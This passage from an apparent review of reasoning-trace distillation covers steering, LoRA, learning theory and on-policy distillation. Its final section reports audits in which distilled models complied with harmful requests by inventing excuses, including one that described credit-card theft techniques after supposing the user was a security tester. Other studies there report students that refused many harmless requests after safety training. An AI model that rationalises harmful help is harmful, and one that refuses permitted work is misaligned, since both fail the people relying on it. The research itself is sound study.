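The researchers adjusted the vector v until adding it made the base model more likely to write the sentence that the reasoning model had written at that point. They also made one general vector for features all traces share, such as writing in the first person.

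Finally, the base model wrote solutions while the reasoning model read along. The reasoning model's activations indicated which behaviour should come next, and a program added the matching vector. It tried several strengths and kept the token that the reasoning model considered most likely. These are the results on MATH500:

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base score | Steered score | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
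|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1 student | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 17.7% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1 student | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3.5% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1 student | 59.1 | 74.6 | 85.7 | 58.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1 student | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57.1% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91% | 12.0% |

(The last two rows give different scores for the same base model, so differences of a few points may be noise.)

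Venhoff and colleagues conclude that base models already have the mechanisms of reasoning and that later training mainly teaches when to use them. But the 91% comes from the model trained with reinforcement learning. For the distilled students, steering recovered at most 58% of the gap on this test. Distillation raised Llama's score by 52 points, and steering recovered fewer than two of them. The researchers suggest that smaller models may have less clean steering directions, but distillation teaching Llama something new would also explain the result. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by Venhoff and co-authors for the finding that distillation can implant new mechanisms.

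The tests of individual components also weaken the claim. In the QwQ experiment, the general vector alone raised the score from 63.4 to 76.8, closing 58% of the gap. Choosing behaviours at random gave 77.8, and replacing the specific vectors with random ones gave 77.2. Using the right vector at the right moment therefore added about 7 points. That effect is probably real, but most of the recovery came from pushing the base model towards the general style of a reasoning trace.

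Steering also shows only that a behaviour is available, and the model may still be unable to use it unaided. In a 1,000-token solution, steering 12% of the tokens means about 120 interventions, all guided by a model that can usually solve the problem. Because this reasoning model also chooses among candidate tokens, it may supply some of the solution's content as well as the timing of the interventions. Venhoff and colleagues reply that 15 vectors carry too little information to supply the answers to hundreds of problems. I think this is right about the vectors, but it doesn't address the reasoning model's choice among tokens.

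In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) identified a direction in the activations of the base Llama-3.1-8B and added it to the activations of both that model and DeepSeek's distilled version of it. The distilled model began to backtrack, but the base model didn't. The base model evidently already had the representation but didn't use it for backtracking, so training must have built that connection. This is the same pair of models for which steering recovered only 3.5% of the gap.

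### Habits that reinforcement learning can build on

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, counted four habits in the text that models write: verification (checking a result), backtracking (dropping an approach that fails), subgoal setting (splitting a problem into steps) and backward chaining (working back from the goal). They gave two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

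Before this training, Qwen already showed all four habits more often than Llama. That matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in successful attempts, and each model made four attempts at a puzzle. A model that backtracks in 20% of its attempts has a 59% chance of backtracking in at least one of the four. If it backtracks in 1% of them, the chance is 4%, and the attempt that includes backtracking still has to succeed.

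To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama before reinforcement learning on Countdown traces that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to show particular habits. After training on traces with backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. Empty traces, and traces filled with placeholder text to the same length, left it at 30% to 35%, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. Traces with the right habits but wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

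These traces all came from Countdown, so the researchers also tried a broader source. They selected mathematical web pages that showed the four habits and had a model rewrite them as 8.3 million tokens of questions, thoughts and answers. Llama matched Qwen after further pretraining on this text and then reinforcement learning. It improved much less when the pages showed few of the habits.

So the same habit can already be present in one base model and largely absent from another. Qwen needed only reinforcement learning to develop it, while Llama needed examples first. But this evidence comes from two small models and one game, and counting habits in text can miss some of them. For example, late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" and just tried combinations until one worked.

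### What small weight changes imply

LoRA, the cheaper form of fine-tuning used in *Compress-Distill*, leaves each original matrix of parameters, W, unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. If W is 5,000 by 5,000, it has 25 million numbers, while a rank-1 update has 10,000.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 QwQ traces, once with LoRA at rank 64 and once with full fine-tuning. LoRA scored 86.6% on MATH500, against 87.8% for full fine-tuning, and 56.2% on LiveCodeBench, against 57.9%. The two tied on AIME 2024. Earlier research had found that LoRA falls well short of full fine-tuning on tasks that require a lot of new knowledge, so Li and colleagues infer that long reasoning may depend more on learning patterns than on acquiring knowledge. This fits the gains that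 Yu and colleagues got from problems their student models could already solve.

Even a rank-1 update produces most of the gain from full fine-tuning. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 LoRA for the same model on R1's traces for the 1,000 s1K questions. The model's score rose from 23.3% to 50.0% on AIME 2024 and from 49.0% to 58.1% on GPQA-Diamond. Full fine-tuning reached 60.0% and 59.1%. The LoRA had less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model.

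For a model with 32 billion parameters, 0.03% is still nearly 10 million numbers, and the training set has roughly 10 million tokens. An update of that size could easily encode something new. Ward and colleagues also caution that larger datasets probably teach mechanisms that theirs didn't.

A much smaller update gives stronger evidence. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers, which control fixed combinations of directions already present in the model's matrices. Training them with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, which is far too little to store a method for solving word problems, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed to solve them.

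The result doesn't hold for imitation. Supervised fine-tuning with 13 numbers reached only 83%, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the information each kind of training provides. A right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit per attempt, and only about success. In imitation, the model must fit every token, including wording that doesn't affect the answer. A larger update may therefore contain mostly style, so its size isn't evidence of new ability either. Their imitation runs also used the dataset's answers rather than a teacher's long traces.

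### Comparing models before and after distillation

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the student that DeepSeek made from it by distillation. On text written by the student, the two models disagreed about the most likely next token at 39.2% of positions. The researchers then trained an add-on for the base model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. The add-on imitates how distillation changed the MLPs, using features that are each active on only a small share of tokens. Combined with the student's non-MLP parameters, it typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained through distillation.

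A language model sorted a sample of these features by the text that activated them. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code, and 8.6% related to reasoning behaviours. Hu and colleagues suggest that distillation may add more subject knowledge than reasoning structure, which would be evidence against the view that student models mainly learn habits.

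But the number of features in a category doesn't measure how much that category affects accuracy. The researchers trained the add-on with OpenThoughts3, which is full of technical text, so a large number of technical features is unsurprising. A feature that responds to geometry shows only that the student now processes geometry differently, perhaps by applying what it already knew more carefully.

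Their experiment on hesitation is more informative because it changes the model's behaviour. They traced words such as "wait" to 2.4% of the features. Removing those features cut response length by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four tests. Much of the visible hesitation therefore seems unnecessary for the student's gains, which is evidence against the idea that the style itself produces them.

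Feature labels need similar caution. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that appeared to represent reasoning in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Between 45% and 90% of these features became active when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text without reasoning, so a feature labelled "checking a result" may only detect the word "check".

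Token probabilities allow a more direct comparison with general instruction data. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) measured how uncertain models are about each next token, and how much of that uncertainty falls on the scaffolding of a trace rather than its content. The scaffolding's share was 14.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 20.9% for the version distilled from R1, and 13.6% for the instruction-tuned version. Distillation thus seems to create more points where the model's reasoning could go in different directions, while instruction tuning doesn't. However, these released models differ in more than one way, and a model that is uncertain about how to continue isn't necessarily good at choosing.

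Yu and colleagues compared activations in the late layers of Qwen3-4B students, using a similarity score that is 1 for equivalent representations. Students trained on correct and on wrong traces scored only 0.38 and 0.40 against the base model, but were nearly identical to each other. Training changed the model a good deal, but whether the answers were correct had little effect on that change. Since the same teacher wrote both sets of traces, the students' similarity could come from a shared style as easily as from shared reasoning habits.

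Comparing two trained students is harder. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examined two students with a crosscoder, which describes several models' activations with one shared set of features. The students' activations differed by only 7% to 12%. The shared description reproduced all the models' activations well but couldn't be used to attribute a change to either student.

Kim and colleagues looked for the weight changes behind the look of a trace. They trained three students of at most 1 billion parameters with LoRA, using teachers that blended a reasoning model with an instruction model, much as Lan and colleagues had done. Students of the teachers that still reasoned shared a group of directions in their updates. Removing those directions from students of the pure reasoning models had these average effects on MATH500:

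| Student | Reflective words per 1,000 | Tokens per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 813 | 26.9% |
| Trained on long traces | 22.0 | 4,820 | 13.9% |
| Same student, shared directions removed | 0.6 | 1,075 | 24.7% |

Adding the directions at double strength to students of the instruction models brought the reflective words back, but those students rarely finished a response. In these very small students, the stored change produces the style of reasoning without its benefits. These particular directions may not be special, because removing random parts of the update worked nearly as well in several cases. For two of the three pairs of teachers, removing the directions may simply have undone most of the training.

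## Mathematical theory of learning from written-out steps

Pretraining makes it hard to isolate what the steps in a trace contribute, so theorists study learners with no pretraining, using tasks they can define exactly. Their results explain why intermediate steps can make an otherwise infeasible task easy to learn, and why a student that copies the steps well can still make mistakes when it generates its own.

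### A task that is hard without the steps

Suppose each question is a string of 100 random bits, and the answer is whether the bits at 10 fixed positions have an odd sum. The learner doesn't know which 10 positions count, and there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets.

The answers contain enough information to identify the right set of bits. Any wrong set gives the correct answer on half of all questions, so each example rules out about half of the remaining sets, and after 60 examples the true set is almost certainly the only one left. Searching for it is difficult because a guess with nine of the ten bits right matches the answers only half of the time, no better than a guess with none right. A neural network learns through small adjustments, and here its error rate doesn't fall as it gets closer to the right set.

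If each example also lists the running total after each hidden bit, written as 1 for odd and 0 for even, the learner can work out the value of every hidden bit. For example, if the totals begin 1, 1, 0, the first three hidden bits were 1, 0 and 1. For each of the ten steps, the learner then only has to find which of the 100 positions holds the right value in every example, instead of searching among 17 trillion sets of positions. A wrong position matches half of the time, so after 20 examples the chance that any wrong position survives at any step is below 0.1%.

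Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer, a small version of the network behind language models. Their steps combine the hidden bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on up a tree. They prove three things:

- From answers alone, a method that uses slightly inaccurate gradients, averaged over the examples, can't learn the task within a certain number of updates. With a very large training set, that number grows exponentially with the length of the input.
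- If the loss covers every step, and the model receives the correct earlier steps as input, a single update is enough. Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces supplies the earlier steps in the same way.
- If the model has to build on its own steps during training, log₂ k updates are enough for k hidden bits, but only with a check that blocks any output based on uninformative steps.

They also trained such models on 64-bit inputs with 32 hidden bits. The model trained on answers alone and the one that built on its own unchecked steps never did better than guessing, although the second model's intermediate steps improved. The models given correct earlier steps or a consistency check solved the task.

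Kim and Suzuki designed this transformer for parity. A fixed component computes the parity of two bits, so the transformer only had to learn which bits to pair. The impossibility result is also limited to a particular way of learning, since Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, can find the hidden set from little more than 100 answers. Written-out steps matter because neural networks don't learn by Gaussian elimination.

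*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) reports a milder version of this advantage in controlled experiments, where transformers trained with traces generalised earlier and reached higher accuracy than those trained on answers alone. For part of the training, the models trained with traces gave some correct answers with incorrect traces.

### How many examples the steps save

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) ask how many examples a learner needs in general in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. They treat the reasoner as one fixed rule that reads the text so far and writes the next token. After T steps, the last token is the answer. The learner starts with a class of candidate rules that includes the true one, and it needs enough examples that, with high probability, it gets at most a fraction ε of new questions wrong.

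The number depends on how flexible the class is. Joshi and colleagues measure this by the VC dimension, d, the size of the largest set of inputs for which some rule in the class fits each possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. A class with d = 3 can fit every pattern on some set of three inputs, but any set of four has at least one pattern it can't fit.

The table shows how the number of examples grows, without constants and smaller terms.

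| Training data and method | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Answers only, worst case | d × T / ε |
| Traces, any one rule that fits them all | d × log T / ε |
| Traces, a vote among several rules | d / ε |

For a trace of 1,000 steps, log T is about 7, so in the worst case traces reduce the growth term more than a hundredfold. Traces help because every step is another example of the same rule, while an answer shows only the combined effect of applying the rule T times.

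Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran prove in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) that the number of examples needed to learn from answers alone can grow at almost any rate from not at all to in proportion to T, depending on the class. Their bound for learning from traces doesn't depend on T, but it has another factor that can be large.

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that when every step uses the same rule, learning to predict a long trace takes no more examples than learning to predict a single token, even though one wrong token makes the trace wrong. However, the method used to prove this is far too slow to use in practice. In *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) achieve the result in the last row of the table with a simpler method when there are only two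 possible tokens. They fit several predictors to random resamples of the traces and choose each token by a vote among them. Their formula gives 19 predictors for 10,000 steps and 95% confidence. A single predictor that fits all the traces can't always avoid the log T factor because it has to be right at every step, whereas the vote can still be right when individual predictors make mistakes at different steps.

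These bounds treat all traces as equally informative. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how much a particular kind of trace reveals. They consider every rule h whose answers are wrong on more than a share ε of questions, and find the one that is hardest to tell from the true rule:

I(ε) = min over h of −log P(h gives the true trace and the true answer)

With |H| candidate rules and an accepted failure chance of δ, the learner then needs at most this many examples:

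(log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

With answers alone, the standard bound uses ε instead of I(ε). If every rule that gets 1% of answers wrong also writes a different trace on half of the questions, then I(0.01) is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69, and the learner needs about 69 times fewer examples. Simulations with two simple kinds of rule closely matched the predictions.

By this measure, the running totals in the parity example add nothing. A set with only its last bit wrong produces the same first nine totals and the same answer half the time, so I is 0.69 with or without the totals. In that task, the steps mainly save computation.

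### Which assumptions real traces break

All of these guarantees assume that the traces follow a rule the student can represent. When they don't, traces can do harm. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty describe a hypothesis class that can fit the answers perfectly but can never fit a whole trace. Training on the traces then gives no guarantee, and the learner would do better to discard them. The small students that did worse with long traces than with short solutions are a similar case, although they could copy parts of a trace.

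Real traces also contain wrong steps, even when their final answers are correct. These errors break the theory's assumptions and remove its guarantee, but the student may still learn. In the parity example, suppose each recorded total has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The difference between two neighbouring totals still gives the right bit 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a wrong position matches 50% of the time. A few hundred examples would be plenty to find the right positions. If the teacher instead used the wrong bit at the same step every time, the student would learn to reproduce that mistake exactly.

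This helps explain why students can learn from many flawed traces but not from consistently false mathematics.

Another assumption is that all the traces follow a single rule. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) considers two sources that always give the same correct answers but reach them through different steps. Either source alone would be easy to learn from. But if the choice of source depends on the question in a way that is hard to predict, learning from both can be as hard as breaking certain kinds of encryption, even when every trace is labeled with its source. A small set from one source can be more useful than a very large unsorted mixture.

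The theorem favors using one teacher, as OpenThoughts3 does, but it is a worst-case result. Developers have trained capable models on traces from several teachers. If several attempts are allowed, it is also easy to avoid the problem the theorem describes by training one predictor per source and trying each one's answer.

Most of this theory assumes that the rule always writes the same next token after the same text. Language models instead pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a trace shows only one of many possible continuations. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, prove that in this random setting, no general formula relates the number of examples needed with traces to the number needed without them for the same accuracy. Traces still reduce the number in specific cases, such as a simple rule that looks at the last d tokens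 and runs for d² steps. The number of examples needed to learn this rule grows roughly as d with traces and as d² with answers alone.

### How errors compound

A student fine-tuned on the teacher's text meets its own mistakes only in use. If each token has an independent 0.01% chance of containing an error, a 1,000-token trace is free of errors about 90% of the time, but a 10,000-token trace only about 37% of the time:

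0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905  0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368

Early mistakes can also cause later ones, because they take the student into unfamiliar text. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the classic worst case, in which each of H steps counts towards the score and one mistake can spoil all the steps after it. The total loss can then grow with H².

The average training loss doesn't show how errors accumulate. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured this accumulation in text from GPT-2 and found that perplexity, a standard measure based on that loss, tracks the error per step but not the accumulation.

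Evidence suggests that errors aren't independent. *LongProc* (2025) tested models on long procedures and generally found that the error rate per entry rose as the output grew longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Removing older turns from the models' input improved their performance, but asking them to check their work didn't fully solve the problem.

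Even so, the 37% figure is too low for reasoning traces, because it is calculated as if no error is ever corrected. A 10,000-token trace at this rate contains one error on average. If the student notices and corrects 90% of its errors, about 90% of such traces will have no uncorrected errors. Long traces can teach the student to do this by showing the teacher correcting its own mistakes. But the teacher may make different mistakes from the student, so the student may not learn to recognise the ones it makes most often.

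*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) raises a different objection to the calculation, arguing that a small share of key tokens account for most of the risk. If only 500 of the 10,000 tokens could spoil the answer, the trace would succeed 95% of the time at the same error rate per token. This improvement depends on errors being spread evenly, because a student that makes most of its errors at those 500 tokens is no better off.

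Foster and colleagues also prove that errors don't always compound. If the student can represent the teacher exactly, uses the same parameters at every step and trains with the usual log loss, the number of demonstrations it needs doesn't have to grow with length, as long as the total score is capped, as it is when only the final answer is marked. In this setting, having the teacher correct the student's own attempts isn't guaranteed to help without further assumptions.

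A small student usually can't represent a much larger teacher, though. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that next-token training can then magnify the unavoidable mismatch in proportion to sequence length, and that no efficient change to the training objective is likely to help much in the worst case. It leaves open whether interacting with the teacher could help more.

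### Having the student write the text

On-policy distillation puts that interaction into practice. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025), a post from the company Thinking Machines, compares ordinary distillation to watching a chess grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but are played from positions a novice rarely reaches. It compares reinforcement learning to playing alone and being told only who won, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves.

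Each round of training has four steps:

1. The student receives a question and writes a response.
2. The teacher reads that response and calculates the probability it would have given each token, without writing anything itself.
3. A program compares the two models' probabilities for each token.
4. Training makes a token less likely if the student rated it higher than the teacher did, and more likely if the teacher rated it higher.

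The usual loss is the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities, p, are from the teacher's, q. At one position, with v running over all possible next tokens, it is:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

The full loss sums this over every position in the student's responses. The common shortcut is to compute log p(yₜ) − log q(yₜ) for only the token the student chose, yₜ. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.01, the term is 3.9, a large penalty. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gave it 0.8, the term is −1.4, which counts in the token's favour.

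The forward and reverse divergences differ in which model's probabilities weight the average. Fine-tuning on sampled traces minimises the forward divergence, which is weighted by the teacher's distribution q and penalises the student for missing anything the teacher might write. The reverse divergence is weighted by the student's own distribution and penalises it for writing what the teacher wouldn't. If a teacher uses two methods equally often and the student uses only one of them, the reverse divergence is about 0.69, while the forward divergence is infinite. Minimising the reverse divergence therefore lets a small student concentrate on what it can do, but makes its solutions less varied.

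Lu first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, which gave 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised this to 70% in about 150 updates. Lu didn't run a larger fine-tuning experiment, but estimated from the fine-tuning curve that reaching 70% by imitation alone would take about 2 million examples. By that estimate, on-policy distillation used about 9 times less computation if the fixed dataset already existed, and about 30 times less if the teacher still had to write it.

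Lu also cites the Qwen developers' comparison of on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning from a similar starting point. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% on AIME 2024 in 17,920 GPU-hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. These GPU-hours don't include the compute used to train the teacher.

### Where on-policy distillation fails

A better teacher doesn't guarantee a better student in on-policy distillation either. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter student that reinforcement learning had already improved. When they used its earlier version as the teacher, the student lost everything it had gained. It fell about as far with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student. The method moves the student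 towards the teacher's way of writing, whether or not that makes the student more accurate.

In their other experiments, teachers helped most when they had gained abilities through extra reinforcement learning and still reasoned much like the student. In successful runs, the overlap between the teacher's and student's most likely tokens rose from 72% to 91%. The teacher's feedback also became less reliable late in long responses, a serious limitation for a method meant to keep errors from building up.

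*When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) traces some failures to the shortcut loss, which gives the student feedback only on tokens it chooses. The student learns that its choice was bad, but not what to write instead. If it gives the teacher's preferred token a probability of 0.0001, it will choose that token about once in 10,000 visits to that position, and even then one update barely changes the probability.

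One such mismatch involved the token that ends a response. In a sample of 200 positions, this token accounted for 32% of the influence that positions had on each other's updates. As training continued, the student produced long, repetitive text, though it still largely agreed with the teacher on each next token. Zhang and colleagues switched to the forward divergence wherever the student gave the teacher's preferred tokens too little probability. This raised average mathematics scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points compared with the shortcut loss.

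In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that is also given a worked solution or a successful attempt. Shenfeld and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of a set of tool-use tasks by itself and all of them when given a demonstration. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a fine-tuned student did (a divergence of 0.68 against 1.26), which helps explain why self-distillation caused less forgetting when the researchers taught one model three skills in turn.

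The teacher's advantage doesn't always transfer. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Imitation: Reflective On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* that existing methods often improve complex reasoning only slightly and can collapse late in training. In failed attempts at science questions, the loss gave a stronger training signal on the valid reasoning before the first mistake than on the sentence containing the mistake. A teacher that has seen one solution tends to favour that solution's approach and wording, so it gives lower scores to other sound approaches.

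In their remedy, the model identifies the first wrong sentence and summarises how to fix it. The teacher receives that summary instead of the full solution, and the loss excludes everything before the mistake. This did better than both standard self-distillation and reinforcement learning in their tests, which covered science questions and tool use but not long competition mathematics. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another kind of failure, in which training with self-distillation as the only objective spread the student's probabilities more evenly across possible outputs.

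### What remains of the dataset

When the student writes the responses, only the questions in the dataset stay fixed. The responses change after every update, so nobody can verify them in advance, publish them as a fixed set or reuse them unchanged for another student. The teacher has to run throughout training and supply its token probabilities, which a service that returns only finished text doesn't do.

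The choice of questions still matters. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that using questions from the teacher's own training brought the two models closer together, but made the student's output much less varied unless the researchers mixed in other questions. Worked solutions can still be useful in self-distillation, where they are included in the teacher's prompt to guide its scores and the student is not trained to copy them.

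Zhang et al. and Li, Zuo et al. both found that on-policy distillation worked better when the student first had a round of ordinary fine-tuning on fixed, teacher-written traces, because the student then gave the teacher's preferred tokens enough probability to sample them.

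## Audits of what else the student picks up

Dataset builders choose traces for the scores they produce, mostly in mathematics, code and science. Training on these traces can also change how a student refuses requests, recalls facts or follows instructions, and researchers usually discover this by auditing finished models. An audit can show that a student behaves differently from an ordinary model, but to show that the traces caused the difference, researchers also need a control student trained on the same questions without the traces. Ren and colleagues had such a control, which most other audits lack, and found that traces made a student more willing to help with harmful requests.

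### Refusing harmful requests

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, gave open reasoning models 313 requests that a model should refuse. The reasoning models gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for their counterparts without reasoning training. The models tested included those DeepSeek distilled from R1 and s1.1-7B, which is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on 1,000 reasoning traces. The researchers fixed the thinking at 500 tokens, far less than these models usually write, so the rates in normal use may differ.

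There was no control trained without reasoning traces. Some of the affected models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, so a student can lose its refusals without copying a teacher's text.

In many cases, the trace contained an excuse for complying. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, s1.1-7B wrote that the user might be a security professional testing defences, then described the techniques. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and found it in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. In more than 85% of these cases, the trace also described the request as harmful or illegal, so the model could still recognise harmful requests. Phrases such as "maybe the user" don't appear in s1.1's training data, so the model didn't copy the excuses directly.

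To test whether the excuses affected compliance, the researchers stopped s1.1-7B at each one and regenerated the sentence until it no longer made an excuse. They compared the model's activations after each version. The excuses raised a measure of compliance by 3.1 and lowered a measure of perceived harm by 2.9, while the replacements changed each by 0.2 or less. Pushing the activations back towards perceived harm also restored many refusals. This is good evidence that the excuses contribute to compliance, but the model also gave many harmful answers without making an excuse.

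Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that small differences in the opening sentence of a reasoning trace could determine whether a distilled student refused, and that the pattern carried over to other students of the same teacher. Perhaps an opening such as "Alright, so I need to figure out how to", which suits a mathematics problem, leads the student to solve whatever follows.

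Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned counterparts on a wider range of behaviour, again without a trace-free control. In models fine-tuned on traces, average toxicity on prompts likely to draw toxic text rose from 17.7% to 41.9%. These models also leaked personal data from the prompt in 83% of cases, up from 22%, even after seeing examples of refusal. But they refused 83% of harmless ethics questions, up from 0.5%. Their accuracy on those questions fell to 26%, which is below chance for a choice between "wrong" and "not wrong". The drop therefore mostly reflects unanswered questions rather than worse moral judgement.

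### Repairing refusals with safety data

Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the same starting model, adding 50 examples of reasoning about a safety policy before answering. The new student refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on GPQA-Diamond and MATH500. It still wrote excuses in about 37% of its safe responses, but it had become less likely to act on them.

Repairing a student with more examples can make it refuse too much. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student refused 1.6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. After training on STAR-1, the 1,000-example set from which Yong and Bach drew their 50, it refused 36.4% of them. It also refused every harmful request stated outright, but refused less reliably when it had to piece the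 request together from fragments.

The format of the safety data matters too. *ThinkSafe* (2026) tested a method that puts the same trace before every refusal, and Qwen3-0.6B trained this way refused 83.6% of harmless requests. Mixing a few reasoned examples into the original training may avoid this problem, but Yong and Bach's main tests covered only harmful requests and reasoning problems.

### Invented facts

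Studies disagree about whether distilled students make up more facts. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares distilled students with the models they were built on, using two sets of short factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after distillation.

| Student | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
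|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, R1 student | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, R1 student | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, R1 student | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, R1 student | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

Four models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning did better than their counterparts on both tests. R1, for example, scored 28.5 on SimpleQA, against 23.8 for DeepSeek-V3. Yao and colleagues conclude that training with both stages reduces hallucination, while distillation alone increases it.

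The comparisons aren't equivalent, though. Qwen3-32B was compared with itself with reasoning switched off, which measures the benefit of thinking, not the effect of training. Accuracy is also only an indirect measure of how often a model makes things up, because "I don't know" scores the same as a made-up answer. The clearest result is that the smallest student lost a good deal of its recall.

Other audits also suggest that students make things up more often. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports much higher hallucination rates on three tests for models trained on long traces or with reinforcement learning. One of the tests was HaluEval, on which Huan and colleagues' student got much worse but Ren and colleagues' student, which was trained for longer, improved. A high rate on HaluEval can therefore be a sign of unfinished training. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that DeepSeek's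 7-billion-parameter student invented software tools more often than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But the student was built on a mathematics model and never had the instruction training that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had, so the traces may not be responsible for the difference.

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing one medical student model before and after distillation. Its answers improved, but the individual steps in its traces became less factually reliable. In a chemistry model, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning cut the share of fabricated claims in the traces from 34.7% to 22.1%, according to *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026). Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers left the share at 22.6%, while a reward that also checked the claims lowered it to 4.3%. Neither study had a trace-free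 control.

### Instructions about form

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) wrote 420 mathematics prompts, each with one to three constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. They then fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models on about 18,000 correct traces from QwQ-32B. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average mathematics score rose from 13.6 to 23.1, but the share of responses that met every constraint fell from 16.0% to 7.9%.

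The other three models started near 10% and lost at most about two points. All four ended at about 8%, which may be close to what a model scores by accident when it ignores the constraints. Again, there was no trace-free control. Reinforcement learning without traces also reduced Qwen2.5-7B's compliance, to 10.5%.

Fu and colleagues suspected that a long trace puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. When they repeated the constraint at the end of the trace, Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, so the model could evidently meet many of the constraints it had been missing. However, its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Reasoning can reduce compliance even without new training. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) found that 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval when prompted to reason first.

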